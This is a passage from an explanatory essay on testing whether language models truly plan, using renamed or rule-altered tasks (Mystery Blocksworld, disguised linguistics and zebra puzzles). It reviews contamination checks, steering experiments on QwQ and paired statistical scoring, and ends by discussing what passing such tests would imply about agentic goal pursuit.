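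That human baseline covers only the ordinary names. The main studies of renamed Blocksworld compare models with classical planners, but this comparison doesn't measure how much harder names like `feast` and `craves` make a problem for someone who has to read it. Without human scores on both versions, we can't tell whether GPT-4's large drop in accuracy, or o1-preview's smaller one, is unusual for a reader who follows the rules.

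People might well do worse on the renamed version. Wu and colleagues expect that people could lose accuracy on altered tasks when time is short, but not necessarily when they have time to revise. They distinguish being able to handle new conditions from the effort it takes to do so reliably. A useful human test would therefore set no time limit and allow pencil and paper. The equivalent for a model is room for a long reasoning trace.

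Such a test would also need more people than the original. If 78% of people solve the ordinary problems and 58% solve the renamed ones, an experimenter needs about 85 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

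## Checking whether the model has seen or recognises the altered task

A model's score on an altered task can also be misleadingly high if the model doesn't work from the stated rules alone. Its training data may have included the test problems and their answers, or only the published names, from which it learned that `feast` stands for `unstack`. A model that has seen neither may still recognise the structure of Blocksworld behind the new words, translate the problem back, and use what it remembers.

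### New problems and new names

Seeing the answers and seeing the names are both forms of contamination. An experimenter can test for each by replacing the problems and the names separately. The table shows the scores to expect from a model that relies entirely on one method.

| How the model gets its answers | Published problems, published names | New problems, published names | Published problems, new names | New problems, new names |
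|---|---|---|---|---|
| remembers the answers | high | low | low | low |
| knows the published names | high | high | low | low |
| recognises the structure | high | high | high | high |
| plans from the rules | high | high | high | high |

The bottom two rows are identical, so new problems and new names can rule out contamination but can't separate recognition from planning.

The new problems have to be large. Four blocks can stand in only 73 arrangements. If we ignore which letter each block has, there are just 223 ways to pair a starting arrangement with a different, fully specified goal. A model trained on a few thousand solved four-block problems could have seen nearly all of them, so a new problem may be one it has already seen with the letters changed.

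One new naming isn't enough either, because some words are harder to work with than others. This is partly why o1-preview's lower score on fresh random strings was hard to interpret. A better test compares the published naming with a dozen or more new ones, chosen without regard to difficulty. Taking the new names from Obadinma and Zhu's trained generator would exaggerate the benefit of having seen the published names, because the generator tends to produce names that make models fail.

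### Why recognition matters

New names only partly disguise Blocksworld. Its actions `pick-up` and `put-down` each involve one block, but `pick-up` has three preconditions and `put-down` has one. The other two actions, `unstack` and `stack`, each involve two blocks and have three and two preconditions respectively. A solver that suspects Blocksworld can therefore identify all four actions by counting the blocks and preconditions in each.

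Recognising a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form is a useful ability. Someone scheduling exams so that no student has two at once may notice that this is the same problem as colouring a map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. They can then use any method that works for maps. A model that recognises Blocksworld from its rules must also have read those rules, so recognition is evidence that the model understood them.

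However, a model that has identified Blocksworld can follow the all-purpose template. Its success would then be weak evidence of how well it would do in a domain unlike anything in its training data.

The simplest way to check for recognition is to read the model's reasoning traces. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used this method to find that Gemini 3.1 Pro had identified four renamed domains. A mention of blocks in a trace is good evidence that the model recognised the task, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't.

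An experimenter can also ask the model what the task resembles. The question may prompt it to look for a resemblance it did not notice while planning, much as DeepSeek-R1 could work out the meanings of new names when asked but did not reliably use them. The question therefore belongs in a separate conversation, and its answer shows only that the model could have recognised the task. Asking the same question about invented domains with no well-known counterpart shows how often the model claims to recognise those too.

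Combining a renaming with a rule change would avoid the problem. If Blocksworld has new names and limited table space, a model that recognises it still can't use the template to solve instances where the limit matters, like the four-block example with room for three blocks on the table.

### The same puzzles under fifteen namings

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how a model handles new names. The researchers gave 300 four-block puzzles to QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Each puzzle appeared with the ordinary names, with the published deceptive names, and with 14 new namings. The researchers later tried five more namings. Each prompt included a solved example.

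QwQ solved 96% of the puzzles with the ordinary names. With the new names, excluding one naming made of random strings, it solved between 5% and 47% according to the paper's text, although one entry in the paper's table is 48%. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved 92% with the ordinary names and 18% with the published deceptive ones. The next table gives QwQ's results for ten of the twenty namings.

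| Words for `pick-up`, `put-down`, `stack`, `unstack` | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65 |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48 |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47 |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast (published) | 33 |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29 |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27 |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14 |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7 |
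| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5 |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5 |

These results show little sign that QwQ had learned the published names. It solved 33% of the puzzles with the published names and an average of 24% with the 13 other real-word namings in the main set. That gap is small compared with the differences among the 13, and three of the 13 gave higher scores than the published names.

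Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that names are harder to reinterpret when they all belong to another activity, such as gardening or a trial. The cooking words don't fit this explanation well, since QwQ solved 27% of the problems with them. The set beginning with `release` has a simpler problem, because its words mean roughly the opposite of what the actions do. The action `release` picks up a block, and `separate` stacks one block on another.

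Random strings were the least effective disguise for QwQ, although they look like the most thorough. QwQ explicitly recognised the task as Blocksworld, matched the strings to the usual actions, and solved 65% of the puzzles with traces of about 2,000 tokens. Successful traces under the published names were typically 15,000 to 20,000 tokens long.

The researchers infer that some version of the disguised task was in QwQ's training data. The strings were new, so QwQ can't have memorised what they stood for, but it may have learned that puzzles full of meaningless strings are often Blocksworld. Or it may have recognised the rules more easily because the strings had no meanings to mislead it. But QwQ solved only 29% of the puzzles that used made-up words such as `flixate`, which have no meanings either.

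Even with recognition, QwQ scored 31 points lower than it did with the ordinary names. It may have made mistakes in translation, or it may have checked its plans less carefully, since its traces were shorter than the average of about 3,600 tokens for the ordinary puzzles.

Kharlapenko and colleagues believe that QwQ was trying to discover solutions under the other namings, not recalling them, because those traces never mention Blocksworld. From reading traces, they report that the model typically compares the start with the goal, works backwards from the goal and tries out actions, then builds a plan and checks it, which looks like planning. But the sample renamed prompt still calls the objects "Block A" and "Block B". This is a strong hint that the task is Blocksworld, and QwQ could have used it without mentioning it.

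Some failures may also have come from the output limit. The researchers stopped each run at 24,576 tokens, and the average trace under the published names was already about 16,000.

### How the names change inside the model

Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined QwQ's internal calculations. A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates it in a series of layers. The vector depends on the preceding text as well as the token itself, so the vector for `attack` can change as the model works on a puzzle.

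At regular points in the traces, the researchers averaged the vectors for each action's name wherever it had recently appeared. They then subtracted the average for all four actions in that naming:

*r̃*<sub>a</sub> = *r*<sub>a</sub> − ¼(*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + *r*<sub>3</sub> + *r*<sub>4</sub>).

The remainder, *r̃*<sub>a</sub>, distinguishes one action from the others. The researchers compared remainders from different namings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

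As the traces went on, the vector for `attack` became more similar to those for `illuminate`, `plant` and the other words for `pick-up`. This similarity levelled off at around 7,000 tokens, typically when QwQ moved from examining single actions to building sequences of them. The vector for `attack` was always less similar to the vectors for words that stood for other actions.

When the researchers compared each naming with the average of all the namings, mismatched actions also became increasingly dissimilar. They take this as a sign that the model was actively telling the actions apart, but much of the dissimilarity follows from the arithmetic. The four remainders in a naming add up to zero, so if one moves one way, the other three must on average move the opposite way.

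The convergence doesn't depend on training in reasoning. When QwQ's base model, the version before that training, read the traces QwQ had written, its vectors converged in nearly the same way, only slightly more slowly. But the base model solved none of the puzzles with the published names when it had to write its own answers, so shared representations are not enough to solve them. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have an advantage because they write the long text over which these representations develop.

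The vectors also came to resemble those from ordinary Blocksworld traces. The similarity was close to zero at the start of the ordinary traces and grew as QwQ worked on the puzzle. QwQ therefore seems to develop the shared representation during the task, whichever names the puzzle uses, and the representation is not just the everyday meaning of "pick up". This makes it less likely that QwQ was silently translating `attack` into `pick-up`.

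A shallower explanation is possible too. The renamed prompts differ only in the names they use, so a vector that encoded an action's position in the list of rules would also become similar across namings.

### Inserting the later vectors early

To find out whether these vectors affect QwQ's answers, the researchers collected them at 7,000 tokens from 40 puzzles that QwQ had solved. They then inserted them at an early stage of its work on 100 other puzzles. Between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, wherever the name of an action or property appeared, they replaced the model's vector *h* in one layer with

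⅔*h* + ⅓*v*,

rescaled to the length of *h*, where *v* was the later vector for that name. This technique is called steering. The next table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the 14 namings other than the random strings. An asterisk marks results that the researchers found statistically significant.

| Inserted vectors | Layer 20 | Layer 30 | Layer 40 | Layer 50 |
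|---|---|---|---|---|
| from the same naming | +1.6* | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| averaged over all namings | +1.8* | +1.4 | +1.4* | +0.9 |
| random | −0.4 | – | – | – |

These effects are small. The largest is about 25 more correct answers out of 1,400. The evidence for them is also weak. The researchers ran nine one-sided tests for improvement, and the lowest p-value was 0.021, but a strict correction for nine tests would require a p-value below about 0.006.

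Accuracy on the published naming rose by as much as 11 points, but that figure is for the best of four layers, and choosing the best layer favours lucky results. The average over all namings also includes the naming under test, so it doesn't strictly show that vectors from some namings help with a different one.

The controls support the result at layer 20 better than the results at later layers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers shuffled the vectors, so that `attack` might receive the one for `overcome`. This lowered accuracy in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 20, as expected if each name needs its own vector. But from layer 30 onwards, the shuffled vectors helped about as much as the correct ones, which the researchers can't fully explain. In the earliest layers, even random vectors raised accuracy, perhaps because they weakened the misleading everyday meanings of the words.

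Two other experiments are consistent with the layer-20 result. Subtracting the vectors that QwQ developed lowered its accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones, with a standard error of about 1.1. Replacing the model's vectors entirely with averages over the namings gave higher accuracy when each action received the correct average. But QwQ still had reasonable accuracy when every action received the same vector, so it must also have got information about the actions from elsewhere in the text.

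These experiments provide some evidence that QwQ comes to treat `attack` and `plant` as the same action, which accuracy alone can't show, and that this helps it solve the puzzles. That would be surprising if QwQ only reproduced plans attached to particular words. The experiments don't show how it chooses its actions, because a model needs to know what each action does whether it searches for a plan or follows the all-purpose template. Vectors converged in several other models too, but the researchers demonstrated successful steering only in QwQ, and only in Blocksworld.

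### Disguising linguistics problems

Tests outside planning offer other ways to separate memory from reasoning. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition in which solvers work out how an unfamiliar language behaves from a few translated examples. A language model may already have been trained on text in the language, so the researchers respelled it by exchanging its letters, in up to six ways per problem.

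Exchanging letters at random could ruin a problem. In Turkish, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after e or i, and *-suz* after o or u, so *ev* (house) becomes *evsiz*. Exchanging e with o and i with u gives *ov* and *ovsuz*, which still follow the pattern. Exchanging only e with o would give *ovsiz*, which breaks it. Specialists therefore wrote a separate set of permitted exchanges for every problem, and two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample. Renaming in PDDL doesn't require this care, because the rules of a planning problem never depend on how a name is spelled.

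The best models answered about 59% of the original questions correctly. GPT-5 had the highest score on the disguised versions, at 48%. Its score fell to 29% when each question was graded by its worst result across those versions. The worst-result score would be lower than the average even if the spelling had no effect, because a model that sometimes makes mistakes has six chances to make one on each question.

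To test whether models could answer from prior knowledge alone, the researchers removed the examples needed to solve the questions. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, but only 2% of the disguised ones. In one case it translated an English sentence into Welsh. The same check would work for renamed planning problems. If a model can write valid plans with the published names when the prompt contains neither the rules nor a solved example, it must have learned those names in training.

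Khouja and colleagues also used five problems from the 2025 competition before they appeared online. On these, the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on fell from 25% to 20%, and GPT-4o's fell from 16% to 9%. The models can't have memorised the answers, so knowledge of the languages probably explains much of the drop. Results for individual languages also suggest this, because some of the largest drops were in widely known ones such as Japanese, Finnish and Italian, and on the harder problems the drop tended to grow with the number of speakers.

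Strange spelling may itself make the problems harder, so the researchers tested 172 people on six of the easier problems, giving half of them the original versions and half the disguised ones. The people given disguised versions scored nearly six percentage points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. On the same six problems, the models' average score fell by 8.6 points, but the reasoning models' score fell by 5.8, about the same as people's. So the drop on these problems is not evidence that reasoning models relied on knowledge of the languages more than people did.

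### Disguising famous logic puzzles

Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, used the Einstein and Zebra puzzles, whose solutions are widely available online. The solver uses clues such as "the Norwegian lives in the first house" to work out the colour, resident, pet, drink and cigar or cigarette brand for each of five houses. Their test, Mystery-Zebra, contains 19 altered versions of each puzzle and 4,250 newly generated puzzles.

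The versions differ in how much they disguise the puzzle. Some replace between one and five of the categories, for example drinks with hobbies. Others keep the categories but replace every item in them, for example yellow with azure. A control version changes only the wording of the clues. The score is the percentage of cells filled correctly, and placing items at random within their categories would give 20%.

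GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle. Their scores fell as more of its categories were disguised, to close to 20% when all five were. They also scored close to 20% when the categories stayed the same but their contents changed. The new wording can't explain much of the drop, because on the Zebra puzzle most models did better with the reworded clues than with the originals, and GPT-4o-mini reached 97%.

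In partly disguised puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 made no errors in the rows that kept their original words, only in the rows with new words. The clues connect the rows, so a solver usually needs the colours to place the pets and the pets to place the brands. A solver working from the clues alone would be unlikely to make errors only in the rows with new words, but a remembered solution would produce this pattern. Unfamiliar words might also cause mistakes, but the new words were ordinary ones, such as hobbies and sports.

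If a disguise only removes the benefit of having seen a famous puzzle, models should do about as well on the disguised version as on a newly generated puzzle of the same size, but they should do worse if it also makes the puzzle harder. Beyer and Reed found that the open models did about equally well on the disguised and new puzzles. However, even the best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged only 34% on new five-by-five puzzles, and most were near 20%, so any added difficulty would have been hard to detect. Each type of disguise also had only three versions per puzzle, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

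Experimenters could also partly disguise planning problems. In Logistics, they could rename everything to do with trucks but not aeroplanes, then do the reverse in a second version. If a model made its mistakes in whichever part had been renamed, the structure of the problem could not be the cause, but difficulty keeping track of the new words still could be.

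## Scoring the test and choosing between explanations

Tests that use renaming, glossaries, changed rules or longer plans each produce another score to explain. Researchers have offered four main explanations of how a model gets its answers, and some of the scores are consistent with several of them.

### Four explanations

The best-known sceptical explanation comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, whose research group built *PlanBench*. Kambhampati (2024) argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that language models do "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of its training data. It can therefore write a plan that appears nowhere in that data without having worked the plan out. Renaming makes a problem harder to match with remembered text, so Kambhampati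 takes GPT-4's collapse on renamed problems as a sign that it had been retrieving.

Approximate retrieval is hard to refute because one can attribute almost any success to a mixture of old solutions. Kambhampati says that even if extra training on planning problems raised a model's scores, it would only have turned planning into retrieval. But his group does accept results as evidence against the explanation. After o1-preview solved renamed problems that earlier models had failed to solve, the group called it an "approximate reasoner".

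Recognition and translation, in which the model recognizes the original problem despite the new names and uses what it has memorized, would mainly explain success. Corrêa and colleagues think this may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro in the domains it identified but doesn't explain the model's results in the others.

A third possibility is that the model follows a general method, working from the stated rules whatever the names are, but makes mistakes. Corrêa and colleagues lean towards this view of the best models. The method need not involve search. They often found Gemini 3.1 Pro using the all-purpose template in its reasoning traces for Blocksworld. A model can follow that template correctly, checking each step against the rules, without comparing where two moves lead.

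Wu and colleagues favour a mixed explanation, in which a model has some abstract skill but also relies on narrow procedures that don't transfer. This is probably true of most models to some degree. But it is compatible with almost any drop in score, so it can only be tested if someone says in advance which tasks the narrow procedures should cover.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Approximate retrieval | Recognition and translation | General method with errors | Mixture |
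|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names | large drop | small drop if the model recognises the task, large if not | small drop on short plans | middling drop |
| Changed rules | large drop, with old solutions among the failures | the same, even if the model copes with new names | drop no larger than the added difficulty, with varied mistakes | middling drop, with some old solutions |
| Longer plans | failure beyond familiar patterns | translation errors add up | steady decline, steeper under new names | decline, steeper where the task is unfamiliar |
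| Supplied glossary | disputed | large recovery | recovery if the names caused the errors | partial recovery |
| Reasoning length | no clear link with difficulty | extra text to identify and translate the task | grows with plan length and unfamiliar names | grows where memory doesn't help |

These predictions are tendencies, and only some of them come from the researchers who hold the views. Renaming alone does little to distinguish the explanations, because a small drop in performance is consistent with a model either recognizing the original problem or using a general method. Changing the rules distinguishes them better, provided that the old solution fails on the altered tasks and those tasks are no harder than the originals.

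The glossary entry is disputed because Valmeekam and colleagues expected a glossary to help only a model that can combine reasoning steps, but a glossary that mentions blocks and towers might also help a model recall a template.

Reasoning length is similarly hard to interpret. On problems with deceptive names, o1-preview used more reasoning tokens when the shortest plan was longer, which simple retrieval does not easily explain. A model that searches would show this pattern, but so would one that translates each step or follows a fixed procedure.

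### Would a planner be unaffected?

A common argument for retrieval is that new names would not affect a planner but do affect the model, so the model does not plan. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and many experiments have confirmed that new names affect models.

The premise about planners is true of classical planners, which treat every name as a label and never confuse two of them.

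Planning, as defined here, only requires choosing actions by working out what they lead to, so someone can plan and still be affected by the new names. For example, a person solving Blocksworld on paper might plan every move and still forget that `province` means clear.

Familiar names can also make planning easier. Anyone who knows what blocks are will not consider pulling one from the bottom of a tower, but with new names they have to check the preconditions to rule that move out. Given enough time they would find the same plan, so renaming would lengthen their reasoning without lowering their accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro did reason for longer on renamed problems, but it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens, so the extra reasoning could also make it fail.

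The argument also doesn't distinguish small drops from large ones. If any drop shows that a model doesn't plan, then Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 problems out of 245 is as much evidence of this as GPT-4's fall from 210 to 1.

One could defend the premise that new names don't affect a solver that plans by setting a higher standard for planning. Kambhampati holds that a shortcut counts as reasoning only if the solver can establish from first principles that it is correct. New names would not affect a solver that met this standard perfectly. But the argument would then show only that the model doesn't meet the standard perfectly, which a single invalid plan for an original task would show without any renaming.

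A more defensible premise is that renaming would lower a planner's score no more than the unfamiliar names would lower the score of a reader who follows the rules. The experimenter then has to estimate that drop, using comprehension checks, questions about the state after each action, and scores from people. GPT-4 failed almost completely on short plans, which is more than a modest reading difficulty would explain, so the argument is still somewhat convincing for GPT-4, though very weak for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even when the argument succeeds, it shows that a model's original score depended on the names, which is a weaker conclusion than that the model cannot plan.

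In *Position*, a set of guidelines for research on planning with language models, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) warn that meaningless or misleading names may confuse a language model, so disguised domains may not reliably test its performance. They would prefer entirely new domains and problems. Their warning is a good reason not to treat a score on renamed problems as a measure of planning ability. But a new domain has no familiar version to compare it with, so it can't show how much a model depends on familiar names.

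### Scoring the same tasks twice

The best way to measure that dependence is to give the model the same tasks in both forms and compare the results task by task. Suppose an experimenter picks 100 starting positions for a well-known puzzle that always has the same goal, and gives each one to a model twice, once with the usual names and once with new ones.

| | Solved when renamed | Failed when renamed | Total |
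|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in the original | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| Failed in the original | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The model's accuracy is 85% on the original tasks and 65% on the renamed ones, so the drop is 20 points. To find the margin of error, score each task 1 if the model solved only the original, −1 if it solved only the renamed version, and 0 otherwise. The average of these differences is 0.20. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives its standard error as

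√(variance of the differences / number of tasks).

The variance here is about 0.263, so the standard error is about 5.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the drop, from about 10 to 30 points.

If the experimenter treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks, the interval would be about 8 to 32. Pairing narrows it because some tasks are hard under any names, and comparing the two forms of each task removes that variation. The interval narrows only slightly in this example, but it narrows more when the model tends to fail the same tasks in both forms.

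McNemar's test shows whether chance could plausibly explain the drop. It uses only the 30 tasks whose result changed. If the names made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so about 15 tasks should have gone from solved to failed. The actual split was 25 to 5. McNemar's statistic is the square of the difference divided by the number of changed tasks:

(25 − 5)² / (25 + 5) = 400/30 = 13.3.

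Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 13.3 or more about once in four thousand. Some researchers subtract one from the difference before squaring it, as in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which would give 12.0. With few changed tasks, it is better to calculate the probability exactly. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models' scores, does this when there are fewer than 25 changed tasks.

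The two percentages are not enough for this calculation. Scores of 85% and 65% can occur with anywhere from 20 to 50 tasks changing outcome, and the statistic falls from 20 to 8 across that range. A study should therefore publish all four counts.

The model's answers vary from run to run, which could explain why it solved five tasks only under the new names. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 saw the same 18 flawed items twice and rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of them. Running the original tasks twice would show how many results change even when the names stay the same.

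Collecting several answers per task reduces this noise. Miller calculates that if the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks, averaging two answers per task cuts the variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half. He advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, because that can change the behaviour under study.

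All these calculations assume that the 100 tasks are independent. Katz and colleagues point out that random generators can produce problems that differ only in the labels on their objects. Several copies of one problem provide little more information than one copy. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. If the same happened in the invented example, the interval would run from about −10 to 50 points, so there might be no drop at all.

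### Points, shares and hidden effects

The invented model lost 20 points, or 24% of its original score, and its failures more than doubled, from 15 to 35. All three figures are correct, but they can rank models differently. On the large competition problems, GPT-4.1 lost fewer points than Gemini 3 Pro, but those points were its entire score, while Gemini 3 Pro lost only 13% of its original score.

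The drop in points measures how much accuracy the model lost on this set of tasks when the names changed, while the share measures that loss relative to its original score. The share is usually more informative for judging whether a skill depends on familiar names, though it becomes unstable when the original score is low. It is also a net figure. The invented model failed 25 of the 85 tasks it had solved before, or 29%, but it also solved five it had previously failed, which reduces the net loss to 24%.

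Very low scores on the original problems, such as GPT-3's on Blocksworld, make the effect of renaming hard to detect because they have little room to fall. Very high scores can also make it hard to detect if the plans are so short that a less reliable model still solves almost everything. Using problems of increasing size makes it more likely that some will produce scores between these extremes.

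Allowing repeated attempts also pushes scores towards 100%. Suppose the invented model had three independent attempts at each task, a validator picked out any correct answer, and the chance of success was the same for every task within each set. The model would solve 99.7% of the originals and 95.7% of the renamed tasks, so the drop would shrink from 20 points to 4 with no change in the model. The effect is largest when a person does the checking, because someone who knows the answer can steer the model towards it without meaning to. Kambhampati compares this with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner.

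### Three more results for the invented model

Suppose the experimenter adds a glossary of the new names, and the renamed score rises from 65% to 82%. Chance is unlikely to explain the 17-point gain, whichever tasks changed, but it could easily explain the remaining three-point gap. This result favours recognition and translation, or a general method whose errors came from misreading the names. It counts against retrieval as Valmeekam and colleagues interpret it, unless the glossary let the model retrieve a template again.

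The experimenter then tries two other namings, without a glossary, and the model scores 40% and 70%. The drop is 20, 45 or 15 points, depending on the names. If retrieval failed whenever the familiar words were missing, all three namings should have lowered the score by similar amounts. The spread could mean that the model uses a general method that some words disrupt more than others. It also fits recognition, if the model recognizes the problem more easily under some names than others. Testing only the 40% naming would have made the model look far more dependent on familiar words.

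Three namings are too few to estimate the average effect. The three scores average 58%, but if we treat the namings as a random sample of possible ones, the 95% interval for that average runs from about 18% to 98%. Adding more tasks would barely narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of names.

Finally, the experimenter restores the usual names and changes the goal, keeping only positions where the old solution fails. The model scores 30%, and most of its wrong answers are solutions to the old goal. A general method applied with errors would produce more varied mistakes, so this result favours retrieval, or recognition followed by retrieval. The experimenter should still confirm that the model processed the new goal, and that the new solutions are not longer or harder to find than the old ones.

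The model could produce most of these results by recognizing a puzzle and recalling its solution. It usually recognizes the puzzle despite the new names, a glossary helps it do so, and it often gives the old answer when the goal changes. But recall doesn't explain the 30% of tasks that the model solved under the new goal, where the old solution would have failed. The best overall explanation is therefore that the model often reuses a solution it knows but can sometimes work from the rules.

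A further test could combine the new names with the new goal. If the model gives the old solution because the problem looks familiar, names that disguise the problem well should make that mistake rarer, and accuracy might even rise above 30%. If the model is using a general method and making errors, the new names should make the task harder still and lower accuracy.

### Applying the published guidelines

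Katz and colleagues' four priority recommendations are to specify the planning problem, check answers independently wherever possible, compare the model with strong and relevant baselines, and use varied problems of increasing difficulty that the model is unlikely to have seen.

Specifying the problem means stating both the domain and whether any valid plan counts or only a shortest one. Finding some valid plan in Blocksworld is easy, because the all-purpose template always works. Finding a shortest plan is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Katz and colleagues warn against generalising to all planning from problems that need no search. A high score on renamed Blocksworld, where any valid plan counts, is therefore weak evidence about domains such as Sokoban.

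The number of objects can also be a misleading measure of a problem's difficulty. If a Blocksworld problem has 20 blocks but its plan has at most ten steps, the plan can move only five of them, since moving a block takes two steps. An experimenter who wants harder problems has to check the length of the plans as well as the number of objects.

The guidelines also warn against a single score that mixes several abilities. Scoring comprehension, legal steps and reaching the goal separately avoids this. Huang and colleagues found that prompting a model to reason step by step increased the share of plans with only legal steps much more than the share that reached the goal.

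For an altered-task test, the baselines should include people as well as a classical planner.

### What a pass leaves open

If a model handled new names, changed rules and long plans equally well, even in domains unlike anything in its training data, that would be strong evidence that it can plan on request. It would not show that the model forms its own goals or pursues any goal unprompted, because the prompt supplies the goal.

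Carlsmith's agentic planning requires more than passing the test, because the system must make and carry out plans that serve its own objectives. A pass would remove one reason to doubt that a model could do this, which is that it may be unable to plan. It would not show whether the model plans when nobody has given it a problem, or whether it chooses its everyday outputs for their consequences. A chess engine, for example, searches ahead expertly but only when someone gives it a position.

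The prompt also lists every action with its preconditions and effects, which a system outside a puzzle would often have to discover for itself. These tests don't measure how well a model plans when it has to discover the rules, and a model that plans well from complete rules may do so badly.

A model's failure also does not show that a system containing the model cannot plan, because the system could pass the problem to a classical planner, as in the tests of GPT-5.4.

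Evidence about unprompted goals has to come from settings where a system can take many actions and nobody has told it what to achieve. If a system in such a setting keeps bringing about the same result, an experimenter could alter the rules so that different actions lead to it. A system that was pursuing the result should then change its actions, while one repeating a habit should carry on as before.
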